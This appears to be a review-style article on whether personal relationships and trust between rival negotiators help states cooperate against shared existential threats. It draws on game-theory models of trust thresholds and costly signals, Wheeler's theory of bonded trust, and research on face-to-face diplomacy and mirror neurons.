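# Personal relationships and trust between rival negotiators in cooperation on shared existential threats

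## Why rival states struggle to cooperate against a threat they share

Rival governments sometimes face a danger that could ruin them both, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic, extreme climate change or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. To reduce it, they usually have to reach an agreement. A small number of leaders, diplomats and scientists do the negotiating, and they may come to know one another over months or years. Scholars of international relations dispute whether the ties between these people affect the outcome. *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) discusses a book on the subject, *Trusting Enemies* by the British scholar Nicholas Wheeler. In the introduction, Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote that every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations with the people across the table, yet "most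 academic theorizing ignores this dimension entirely".

Presidents have disagreed about the value of personal diplomacy. McFarland, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *A Roundtable on Tizoc Chavez, The Diplomatic Presidency*, quote Joe Biden's view that "all politics is personal, particularly international relations", but also quote Dwight Eisenhower, who called the idea of a president going abroad to negotiate "just damn stupid". The historian Jeffrey Engel adds that the presidents with the most diplomatic experience tended to play down the personal touch in private with their advisers.

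### Why a common danger is not enough

The Canadian scholar Nathan Sears used "existential threat" to mean a danger that could at least bring down civilisation and at worst end the human species (*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post that reproduces his abstracts). He wrote mainly about dangers that humans create. Two rivals share such a threat when it would harm both of them, whichever one set it off.

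Sears studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972) and AI since 2014, and concluded that great powers fail to act when they fear each other more than they fear the threat. Rivals may also disagree about whether the threat exists. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain how states adopted the atomic bomb and then kept it. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disputed whether the bomb was an existential threat at all when it was invented. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were similarly divided over AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported,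 while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control.

Rival states can fail to cooperate even when both see the danger and want to avert it. Jervis (1978) used a parable from Rousseau to show how in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each has reason to worry that another may misunderstand the plan, chase a rabbit on impulse, or doubt a third member of the party. A hunter who voices this suspicion makes it worse, because the others then expect him to leave.

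In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other standard model, cooperation is harder because each side would most like to defect while the other cooperates. To defect is to abandon the joint effort, for instance by arming while the other side disarms. The table shows how one state ranks the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for one state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Best | Second |
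| It defects, the other cooperates | Second | Best |
| Both defect | Third | Third |
| It cooperates, the other defects | Worst | Worst |

Officials sometimes think in these terms. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 that compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building, but its writer never considered the case in which neither side built.

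Cooperating alone is the worst outcome in both games, and Jervis thought that fear of it did more than anything else to drive rivals apart. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal may chase the rabbit even if he largely trusts his companions. Existential threats make joint failure worse, which favours cooperation. But where the danger is also a weapon or a source of power, they also make it more dangerous to be the only one to hold back. American advocates of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that if the Soviet Union got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Their opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, and so could wait.

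Climate change and natural pandemics are less like this. A Council on Foreign Relations essay calls them "threats without a threatener", a phrase from Gregory Treverton and his colleagues. A government that cuts emissions while its rival does not will lose money and perhaps some industry, but it won't expose itself to conquest by doing so. Evidence about trust from one kind of threat may therefore apply poorly to the other.

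Rivals also frighten each other without meaning to. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own defence alarm another into arming. Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right about the purpose of the German ships, but the British tended to overlook that their own fleet, whatever they intended by it, threatened German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

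A government that shares a threat with a rival has to decide what sort of rival it faces. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter greedy states, but shows of strength are a less simple remedy for insecure ones. The two may look much the same from outside. Even a correct answer would not settle the matter for good, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a state that is content today may not be in ten years.

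### Trust, talk and proof

Trusting a rival means being willing to risk harm from it because one expects it not to take advantage. A rival is trustworthy if it prefers to return cooperation rather than exploit it, whether or not anyone believes this. States have often misjudged their rivals, distrusting trustworthy ones as well as trusting untrustworthy ones.

Andrew Kydd, whose models of trust are the best known in the field, treats trust as a belief about the other side's preferences. In his view, a government cooperates once its confidence in that belief passes a "trust threshold". Wheeler (2008), following the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects that pure egoists can never give up a profitable chance to exploit someone, and that real trust requires people who would give one up. He therefore later distinguished calculative trust, which rests on a continuing estimate of interests and risks,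 from bonded trust, in which two leaders no longer calculate the risk that the other will betray them.

The standard argument that a government can't learn whether its rival is trustworthy by asking comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which analyses a state deciding how much territory it can seize without provoking a fight. Suppose the opposing state can first announce what it would fight for, with no penalty for lying. If the first state paid any attention, its opponent would make whichever announcement led to the smallest seizure, whether or not it was willing to fight. The first state knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. Scholars call such statements cheap talk. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but officials in Berlin had expected "some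 blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect on them.

Fearon was writing about threats, but the logic also applies to friendly assurances, since a state that plans to cheat will profess as much goodwill as one that does not. The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act that a hostile or insincere state would be less willing to take. One example is deep cuts to the forces a state would need for an invasion, which hurt it more if it plans conquest. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states will.

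Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that proving peaceful intent is systematically harder than proving willingness to fight. The signals that would reassure a rival often leave even an honest sender more exposed, so honest states hesitate to send them and end up looking like dishonest ones. A state whose power is growing has an incentive to behave well until it is strong, whatever its intentions, so its good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it will behave later. The state receiving a signal may also be unable to tell which issue a friendly act was about, and so whether it bears on anything that state cares about.

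Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that cheap talk can be informative. A government that makes a threat also changes how others see its intentions, and it knows this is dangerous, so it will tend to make the threat only if it is resolved to carry it out. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, he cites other ways cheap talk can inform, including Anne Sartori's argument that states keep their word in private to protect a reputation they will need again. But the argument about danger works better for threats than for assurances, because a bluffer would rather not put the other side on guard, whereas honest and dishonest governments benefit equally from putting it at ease.

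Verification, meaning inspection or monitoring that lets one side check whether the other keeps an agreement, can ease some of these difficulties. It gives a state warning of cheating and therefore time to respond, although it does not reveal what the other government wants. Jervis pointed out that a state that can survive being cheated need not choose at the same moment as its rival, but can wait to see what the rival does and then respond. Verification has the same effect if it exposes cheating before the cheating becomes decisive.

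This talking and checking happens through several channels. Track 1 is official negotiation between governments. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports one example, the September 2026 talks in which the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Track 2 brings together experts, former officials and other private people. In Track 1.5, serving officials meet with outside experts but speak in a personal capacity. The United States Institute of Peace describes the unofficial tracks as places to float ideas and build trust over years, and thinks they work best with some connection to formal policy. The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began on Track 2 and ended on Track 1 in 1993.

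### Liking, respect, and trust in a person or a state

When negotiators praise a "good relationship", they may mean liking, respect, trust in a person or trust in a state. Liking is enjoying someone's company. Respect is judging a counterpart to be competent and serious. Trusting a person means expecting them not to cheat even when they could gain by it. Trusting a state extends that expectation to its government, its army and future governments. A diplomat might dislike her counterpart, respect his grasp of the subject and believe his word, but still doubt that his government would honour it.

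George H. W. Bush liked and cultivated many foreign leaders, but he kept his liking for them separate from policy. McFarland and colleagues quote him as saying that he could not change his position just because Mikhail Gorbachev might like him, and that Gorbachev "damn sure isn't going to change his because I like him". Bush also readily showed respect, and told François Mitterrand that he needed his advice. Engel doubts that any historian can tell when such flattery was sincere and when it was tactical.

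Rival leaders can reach agreement without liking each other. In the exchange that Jervis and colleagues published, Janice Gross Stein recalls that Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely. In her reading, Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977 still persuaded most senior Israeli leaders that he wanted peace, and a lasting treaty followed after hard bargaining and a great deal of American help. Wheeler replies that Begin himself did not take the visit as proof of peaceful intent.

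Trust between leaders may also fail to extend to their states. Wheeler distinguishes a leader's intent and integrity from his ability to deliver what he promises. In Wheeler's account, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, came to trust each other in the late 1990s, but Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, did not share that trust and wrecked their peace process by attacking at Kargil. Political scientists use the term "aggregation problem" for the question of how trust between two people becomes trust, or policy, between two states. In her review, Keren Yarhi-Milo finds that neither Wheeler's book nor most other work on the subject has solved this problem.

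### Four rival answers

There are four main views of what personal trust does. Each implies a different historical record, but more than one could be true. For example, trust could help to open a negotiation that only inspection can sustain.

Wheeler argues that personal trust is a cause of cooperation. In his account, leaders who meet and bond can correctly read each other's peaceful signals, which strangers would dismiss as tricks. His main example is Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev. Good evidence for this would be an episode in which trust changed, little else did, and governments then accepted terms they had previously refused. Private papers are better evidence of trust than public toasts. Wheeler looks both for talk of a bond and for signs that the leaders had stopped hedging against each other.

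A sceptic would call trust between rival negotiators a by-product of shared interests. Ehud Barak took roughly this view as Israel's prime minister. *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, a student essay on E-IR, quotes his reply when asked whether he trusted Yasser Arafat: "The real question is not whether we trust him". What mattered, he said, was whether some agreement would leave both sides better off. Summits make this view hard to dismiss because, as Stein notes, officials generally arrange them only once they are fairly confident of a deal. A friendly meeting and a signed agreement may therefore both follow from interests that had already converged. Evidence that interests shifted before relations warmed would support the sceptic, as would durable agreements between leaders who never trusted each other.

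Others hold that verification makes trust unnecessary. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006), a review of Kydd's book of the same name, lists the usual explanations of cooperation between states: they cooperate on condition that others do, build institutions, or follow a dominant power. The list does not include personal trust. If verification is enough, agreements between distrustful governments should hold as long as inspectors can see what matters and fail when they cannot, however well the leaders get on. But governments must first agree to let the inspectors in. Brian Rathbun, whom the E-IR essay quotes, argues that states need a reservoir of trust before they can build institutions to manage distrust. Wheeler's *Can Adversaries Become Friends?* describes the deadlock this produced between the United States and North Korea in 2018. On one reading, North Korea wanted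 trust to come before disarmament, while the United States wanted verified disarmament first.

The last answer is that personal trust is dangerous because it misleads. Wheeler takes this seriously too. He and Marcus Holmes use the term "fake bonding" for a relationship in which at least one leader feigns the attachment, perhaps to lull the other into concessions he can exploit. Evidence for this answer would include experiments in which people who meet a liar become more confident without becoming more accurate, and cases in which a leader made a concession because of a friendship and the other side's records show that it had planned this. Such records are rare for recent summits. When Wheeler wrote in 2019 about Trump and Kim Jong-un, who had each professed trust in the other, he had no private letters, memoirs or meeting notes to check their words against.

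## Models of how much trust cooperation needs

Game theorists study trust with models in which each government either cooperates or defects. These models leave out a great deal, but researchers can use them to calculate how much a government must trust its rival before cooperating makes sense. In Andrew Kydd's model, the best known, the trust required can range from slight confidence to near certainty, depending on what the government would gain if its trust proved right and lose if it proved wrong.

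### The trust threshold

Kydd's model combines the two games described above, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Economists also call the Stag Hunt the assurance game, because all a player needs in order to cooperate is assurance that the other will too. Four letters stand for what one state receives:

- R, if both sides cooperate
- T, if it defects while its rival cooperates
- P, if both defect
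- S, if it cooperates while its rival defects

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff for defecting against a cooperating rival (T) is larger than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), and a state does better by defecting whatever it expects its rival to do. In the assurance game R is larger than T, so a state does better by cooperating if it expects its rival to cooperate.

In a 2000 article and his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd assumed that each government knows its own preferences but not its rival's. Trustworthy states have assurance game preferences, and untrustworthy states have Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. A trustworthy government's trust is the probability, p, it assigns to its rival also being trustworthy.

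Assume for now that a trustworthy rival will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will not. A government that cooperates can then expect pR + (1 − p)S on average, and one that defects can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is better when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

and solving for p gives the trust threshold:

p* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

P − S is what a government loses by trusting an untrustworthy rival instead of defecting against it. R − T is what it gains by trusting a trustworthy one instead of defecting. If the loss is six times the gain, trusting is worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is trustworthy are at least six to one.

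The payoffs in the table are invented, but they show how far the threshold can move.

| Situation | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 4 | 3 | 1 | −5 | 0.86 |
| Joint failure becomes a catastrophe | 4 | 3 | −4 | −5 | 0.50 |
| Cooperating alone also becomes far worse | 4 | 3 | −4 | −20 | 0.94 |
| Verification limits the loss from cooperating alone | 4 | 3 | −4 | −6 | 0.67 |

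In the ordinary rivalry, a government that sincerely prefers cooperation will refuse it even when it is 80% sure its rival is trustworthy. A shared catastrophe lowers the confidence it needs to 50%, because defecting no longer keeps it safe and it has less to lose by taking a chance. If acting alone were better than nobody acting (P below S), a trustworthy government should cooperate whatever it believed about its rival.

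The third row more closely resembles two states that fear both a common disaster and each other. Joint failure is as bad as before, but a state that holds back alone now faces ruin, so the threshold rises to 0.94. A shared existential threat can therefore make cooperation harder than in an ordinary rivalry.

That row keeps T at 3, which assumes that a state could benefit from defecting alone. This is wrong for some dangers, because one reckless party could ruin both. If T fell to −3 while the other payoffs stayed the same, the threshold would drop to 0.70. A state that would otherwise have exploited its rival might also lose its reason to do so, and would then count as trustworthy in Kydd's sense. But its leaders would have to believe in the danger, so persuading a rival that the threat is real may help cooperation as much as persuading it of one's good intentions.

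Verification changes S by limiting what the honest side can lose, which lowers the threshold in the last row from 0.94 to 0.67. Jervis reached the same conclusion without a formula. He thought the best situation was one in which a state would not suffer greatly if others cheated but would if cooperation collapsed. He compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, a politically stable island, could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and feared revolution at home, so it would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear.

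Personal ties can raise a government's estimate of p, while verification lowers the threshold that p must reach. A government that is 70% sure of its rival and faces the payoffs in the third row would find cooperation worthwhile if inspection lowered the threshold to 0.67. Without inspection, an envoy would have to raise the government's confidence to about 95%, which is a lot to expect of a personal relationship because it means moving the odds from roughly two to one to nineteen to one.

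Unlike friendship, verification also protects a government whose estimate of its rival's trustworthiness is wrong. Suppose the true chance that the rival is trustworthy is 50%, but warm meetings have convinced a leader that it is 95%. With the payoffs in the third row, he will cooperate, and his expected payoff will be −8, compared with −0.5 if he defected. Ties between leaders help only if they make the estimate more accurate, or if the estimate was too low before.

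The formula also understates how much trust cooperation needs, because a trustworthy rival has a threshold of its own and may defect out of fear. If there is a 70% chance that the rival is trustworthy, and an 80% chance that a trustworthy rival trusts enough to cooperate, the chance that it cooperates is 56%. Each government therefore has to be confident that the other side is trustworthy and that the other side trusts it, so a negotiator has to reassure the rival government as well as his own.

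### Learning from a costly signal

Governments can revise their estimates as they watch each other. The rule for doing this consistently is Bayes' theorem, which weighs how likely an action would be from each kind of rival. Suppose a government starts with a trust of 0.4, and its rival then withdraws some tank divisions from the border. Suppose also that 90% of trustworthy states would do this in the rival's position, and 30% of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be trustworthy, and 36 of them would withdraw the tanks. Of the 60 untrustworthy ones, 18 would. So 36 of the 54 states that withdrew tanks would be trustworthy, and the government's trust should rise to 0.67:

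(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.67

The signal is informative because trustworthy states are three times as likely to send it as untrustworthy ones. Each further signal of equal strength would multiply the odds by three again, so a second would bring trust to 0.86 and a third to 0.95. One signal is just enough to reach the table's threshold with verification, but passing the 0.94 threshold without verification takes three. This assumes the signals are independent, but a government running a deliberate deception would send all three.

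Failing to send a signal should also change how much a state is trusted. In the same example, only 4 trustworthy states and 42 untrustworthy ones would keep their tanks in place, so trust in a state that did so should fall to 0.09.

The same arithmetic applies to a friendly meeting. If 90% of trustworthy leaders would seem sincere, but so would 80% of untrustworthy ones, the meeting should raise trust only from 0.40 to 0.43. If only 30% of untrustworthy leaders would seem sincere, it should raise trust to 0.67, as much as in the tank example. Much of the dispute about personal diplomacy is over how many untrustworthy leaders can seem sincere.

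### Starting with a smaller risk

Kydd's theory of reassurance is about how trustworthy states can signal that they are trustworthy. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the version they later tested in a laboratory. In it, two states choose twice whether to cooperate. After the first round, each sees what the other did and revises its trust. The stakes can be smaller or larger in the first round than in the second.

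If the first stakes are very small, an untrustworthy state will cooperate too, because it gives up little and may lull its rival into cooperating when more is at stake. Cooperation then doesn't show whether a state is trustworthy. If the first stakes are very large, even trustworthy states will refuse the risk. Stakes in a middle range reveal which states are untrustworthy, because those states defect for the immediate gain while trustworthy ones cooperate.

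In Kydd's model, there is always some cooperative step that a trustworthy state will risk and an untrustworthy one won't. Offensive realists, who hold that states can never know each other's intentions and must assume the worst, doubt that such steps exist in practice. In the model, both kinds of state lose the same amount if they cooperate alone, but only the untrustworthy kind also gives up a gain by not exploiting its rival. Trustworthy states are therefore always willing to run somewhat larger risks for cooperation. The less trust there is, the smaller the first step must be and the narrower the range of steps that will work. Kydd still concluded that states that want only security can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

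That conclusion needs some qualification, because the model has another equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds and neither side can do better by changing its choices alone. Kydd set this aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better. But it suggests that talk has a modest use. Two governments that are both willing to cooperate may still need to know that the other is about to, and conversation can help with this even if it can't expose a liar. A suitable first step may also be hard to find. A hostile state must dislike taking it, an honest state must be able to survive if it proves to be a mistake, and there must be time for a second round.

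The psychologist Charles Osgood of the University of Illinois had proposed something similar during the Cold War, without the mathematics. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a campus meeting that the arms race offered hope because it showed that the great powers responded to each other's moves, and so might also match each other's restraint. He called his plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and published it as a book in 1962.

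Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted his ground rules. A government should announce each conciliatory step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to respond in some form. The steps should be varied and unpredictable, with some concerning science or trade and others weapons. The government should take greater risks only as the rival reciprocates, but continue its initiatives for a considerable time even if the rival does not. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that each step should be small and reversible enough to leave the country safe, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. The usual example is John F. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963.

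Osgood and Kydd agree that a government should start with a limited risk and increase it as trust grows, and neither plan requires the leaders to know each other. They differ over what to do if the rival does not reciprocate. In Kydd's model, a rival that defects in the middle range has shown that it is untrustworthy, so there is no reason to try again. Osgood expected a frightened rival to dismiss the first few gestures as tricks, so he wanted the gestures to continue. Continuing makes sense if governments often misread signals, but it also gives a hostile state more time to take concessions without returning them.

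### Cooperation through repetition

Rivals may be able to cooperate without much trust if they expect to keep dealing with each other. *The Evolution of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Axelrod, describes a tournament in which game theorists submitted computer programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each player got $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got $5 and the other got nothing. The simplest program, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. It also won a second, larger tournament, whose entrants knew the results of the first.

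Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a player will never cooperate again with anyone who has defected against it. Its opponent can gain $2 once by defecting, taking $5 instead of $3, but will then lose $2 in every later round, getting $1 instead of $3. Defection brings no net gain if the players expect at least one more round on average, which means that the chance of a further round is always at least one half. This holds even if the opponent is entirely selfish and both players know it.

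Axelrod's historical example is the trench warfare of the First World War, in which soldiers on the western front often held back from killing when the other side did too. One soldier wrote in 1915 that it would be easy to shell the road behind the German trenches, crowded with ration wagons, but that the Germans would then cut off British rations. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each could punish the other, and they kept up the arrangement against their commanders' orders. Axelrod concluded that the foundation of cooperation is "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship".

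Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, defines trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you when I am sure that you value our relationship enough to want it to continue, which gives you a reason to take my interests into account. This is closest to what Wheeler calls calculative trust. Kydd would not call it trust, because a state that behaves well only from fear of losing future cooperation would still prefer to exploit its partner. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but on Hardin's account personal ties can help, because two leaders who value working together have a reason to keep their commitments even if neither is especially honourable.

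That reason lasts only as long as they expect to go on working together. If both players know which round will be the last, each will defect in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Axelrod's answer is that players rarely know when their dealings will end. This is usually true of states, but a president in his final year knows when he will leave office. This is a reason to prefer a relationship between governments, which can outlast the leaders, to one between the leaders alone.

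Repetition also works less well when a single betrayal could be decisive. A player deters defection by threatening to retaliate in the next round, but a state that has lost its forces in a surprise attack may be unable to retaliate, leaving the attacker with its gain. The victim has also had no chance to learn from a less serious mistake. Hardin argued that the same limit applies in private life, where even people who deal with each other regularly can't rely on trust when the sums are very large. He asked who would sell a house for twenty years of monthly payments under a contract that no court would enforce.

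Axelrod thought that arms control agreements can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they build up too far for its response to deter the other. For the threats where a betrayal could do the most damage, repeated interaction therefore depends on verification to sustain cooperation. It should work better for slow dangers such as climate change, where a government that finds its rival cheating this year can still respond next year.

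Checking whether a partner has cooperated takes resources, and some theorists think trust is valuable because it lets people check less. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025) measures trust by how often a player chooses not to spend resources finding out what its partner did. Trusting players in this model check every round until the partner has cooperated often enough, and then check only occasionally. Checking less is worthwhile when each check takes substantial resources and an undetected defection does limited harm. When the threat is existential, an undetected defection could be catastrophic, so even governments on good terms have reason to keep inspecting each other.

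### What the models leave out

All these models treat a state as a single player with fixed preferences and two possible moves, but real governments have factions and can offer partial or ambiguous concessions. The models also don't explain where preferences come from, so they can't represent a leader who comes to care about his counterpart and changes what he wants. They fit bonded trust poorly too, since a leader who has stopped calculating the risk of betrayal isn't comparing that risk with a threshold. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority.

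For personal diplomacy, the models' most important omission is how people perceive signals. They assume that every player sees what the other did and revises its beliefs correctly. Yoder and Haynes therefore distinguish a signal's objective credibility, which is how much more likely it is to come from a trustworthy state than an untrustworthy one, from its subjective credibility, which is how much it actually changes beliefs.

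An experiment at Purdue University tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. A computer paired the subjects at random and gave each the payoffs of either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy player. Each subject knew their own type and whether their partner had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being trustworthy. The pairs played two rounds for money, and between rounds each subject guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were.

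In some respects, the subjects behaved roughly as Kydd predicted. Untrustworthy players became less willing to cooperate as the first-round stakes rose, so cooperation became better evidence of good intentions. Trustworthy players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players did best when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

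But they cooperated far less than predicted. Under the best conditions, with high initial trust and equal stakes in both rounds, the model predicted that all trustworthy pairs would cooperate in the second round, but only 54% did. When initial trust was low, between 60% and 80% of such pairs failed even at intermediate stakes. Initial trust therefore mattered more than Kydd's conclusion suggests, so anything that raises it before the first concession, including personal acquaintance, could matter more too.

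Undue pessimism was part of the trouble. Trustworthy players defected in the first round 43% of the time in conditions where cooperating was the better choice. In one of these conditions, cooperating would have earned them an average of $0.91 and defecting $0.65. The players who defected also learned less from their partners' behaviour. When a partner cooperated, the defectors' trust rose by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for players who had cooperated, and the defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Risk aversion may explain some of the defections, but not the less accurate guesses.

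Experienced officials might do better than students, though Yoder and Haynes doubt the difference would be large. In other ways the subjects had an easier task than officials do, because they knew the payoffs and the odds, and the computer showed unambiguously whether their partner had cooperated. A government that sees a rival cut its army has to work out whether the cut is a concession, a way to save money or a trick. Jervis noted that leaders in the same objective situation can also differ in how much they will give up for extra security and in how readily they see another state as a threat. The subjects could not talk to each other, so the experiment does not show whether a conversation would have made the pessimists more accurate or only more hopeful.

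## Theories of trust and respect formed in person

Kydd's model takes a government's initial trust in its rival as given and shows what follows from it. Other scholars of international relations have turned to psychology and sociology to explain where that trust comes from and what happens to it when two leaders meet. They disagree about whether meeting helps leaders know their rivals or only makes them feel that they do, and about how much depends on what the leaders were already like.

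### Wheeler's path from enmity to trust

A leader who regards another state as an enemy tends to explain away evidence that it has changed. The political scientist Ole Holsti described an extreme form of this, the "bad faith model", in which a leader takes an adversary's hostile acts as proof of its character and attributes its friendly acts to pressure. Costly signals may not persuade such a leader. In the earlier example of a rival that withdraws tanks from the border, the leader would think an untrustworthy state just as likely to do this as a trustworthy one, and so would learn nothing from the withdrawal.

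Wheeler's answer, in *Trusting Enemies* (2018), is that the relationship between the leaders has to change first. In the exchange that Jervis and colleagues published, he and his reviewers set out an argument with roughly five steps:

1. Each leader has what Wheeler and Ken Booth call "security dilemma sensibility". He can see that the other side may be acting from fear, and that his own country may have caused that fear.
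2. The leaders meet, and each finds in the other's manner an "index of trustworthiness", meaning signs that seem too closely tied to a person's real intentions to be an act.
3. Each comes to see the other as a human being and to treat the other's security as part of his own interests.
4. Both stop calculating the risk that the other will betray them.
5. Each can now correctly interpret the public acts by which the other tries to show peaceful intent.

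In Kydd's model signals produce trust, whereas Wheeler thinks that the deepest trust has to exist before leaders can read the signals properly.

Of the book's three pairs of leaders, only Reagan and Gorbachev went through all five steps and reached agreement. Vajpayee and Sharif did not bond at their first two formal meetings. They did at the third, a private lunch during the United Nations General Assembly in September 1998, but Pakistan's army then wrecked their peace process. In the last case, Barack Obama reached out early in his presidency to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but the two never met.

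Stein concludes from this record that Wheeler's conditions are "extraordinarily demanding". The whole process fails if any one of them is not met, and she suspects that the theory is elegant but largely irrelevant to international politics. Wheeler replies that bonding is a matter of degree. George H. W. Bush left the 1989 Malta summit with a warm view of Gorbachev, yet a few months later he was still weighing whether to believe Gorbachev's assurance that there would be no violence in the Baltic republics. Wheeler thinks the theory covers relationships like this one as well as those in which leaders have stopped calculating whether to trust each other.

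The reply makes the theory apply more widely but less distinctive. If a partial bond is enough for a leader to read his rival well while he goes on calculating, it is harder to say what the bond adds to ordinary calculative trust. Sadat's visit to Jerusalem, Stein's main counterexample, raises the same doubt, because in her account most senior Israeli leaders read it correctly without any bond.

Yarhi-Milo asks whether judging a rival's trustworthiness comes before the bond or results from it. Wheeler treats the index of trustworthiness as a precondition for bonding, but he also writes that bonded trust must exist before leaders can interpret signals accurately. She doubts that both can be true. Wheeler answers that the two claims concern different kinds of evidence. What leaders notice about each other in the room makes the bond possible, and the bond then helps them interpret acts of state,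 such as a troop withdrawal. This removes the contradiction, but if leaders can't tell from a person's manner whether he is trustworthy, they will sometimes bond with the wrong person and then misread what he does. Wheeler accepts that intuitions formed face to face may be wrong, and that acting on them is dangerous when the other leader means harm.

Evidence against the theory is hard to find. Wheeler does not count continued military planning against a rival, because governments may hedge while their leaders do not. He would count proof that the leaders themselves were still calculating, but such proof is usually in private papers. A clearer counterexample would be two leaders whose papers showed complete trust but who kept mistaking each other's peaceful moves for tricks. Researchers would also need to include leaders who felt a bond with someone who was deceiving them. A study limited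 to bonded pairs would leave them out, because bonded trust, as Yarhi-Milo summarises it, exists only between two leaders with peaceful intentions.

### Reading intentions face to face

Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, makes the stronger claim that meeting in person gives leaders some access to each other's intentions. He notes that theorists had dismissed such meetings as cheap talk. He argues that when one person watches another speak and move, his brain simulates what the other is doing. Much of this process is automatic on both sides, so a speaker can't fully control what he gives away, and a meeting carries information that the same words in a letter would not.

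Holmes (2018), in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, applied the idea to cases from the Munich crisis to the end of the Cold War. He argued that leaders who met could reassure each other of defensive aims and detect aggressive ones. In her review of the book, de Posch (2018) writes that most theorists had neglected the subject because they thought nobody could know another leader's intentions, and because most of the evidence was insiders' recollections, which are hard to generalise from.

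The dispute over the theory's biology concerns mirror neurons. Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) recounts their discovery in 1991, when Vittorio Gallese and Giacomo Rizzolatti were recording from monkeys' brains at the University of Parma. Gallese noticed that some cells that fire when a monkey performs an action also fire when it watches someone else perform the same action. Researchers later proposed that these cells let an observer understand an action "from the inside", including the reason for it. Holmes built on this proposal, but later work counts against it. The review *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* concludes that the brain areas in question help with simple tasks, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not with inferring what someone intends.

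Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, tested whether these regions help people identify the purpose of an action as well as the movement. They showed 36 volunteers pictures of mimed hand actions, each with a short phrase, and asked whether the two matched. Some phrases described the movement, such as "to turn", and others its purpose, such as "to open". During the task, magnetic pulses targeted either a mirror neuron area at the front of the brain or a control site at the top of the head. The volunteers took about 885 milliseconds to answer when the pulses hit the mirror neuron area and about 788 when they hit the control site. Their ability to identify purposes suffered only to the extent that their ability to identify movements did. In a second experiment, brain scans showed widespread activity in mirror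 neuron areas while people identified movements. Identifying purposes added activity in other regions, which people use to reason about what others think.

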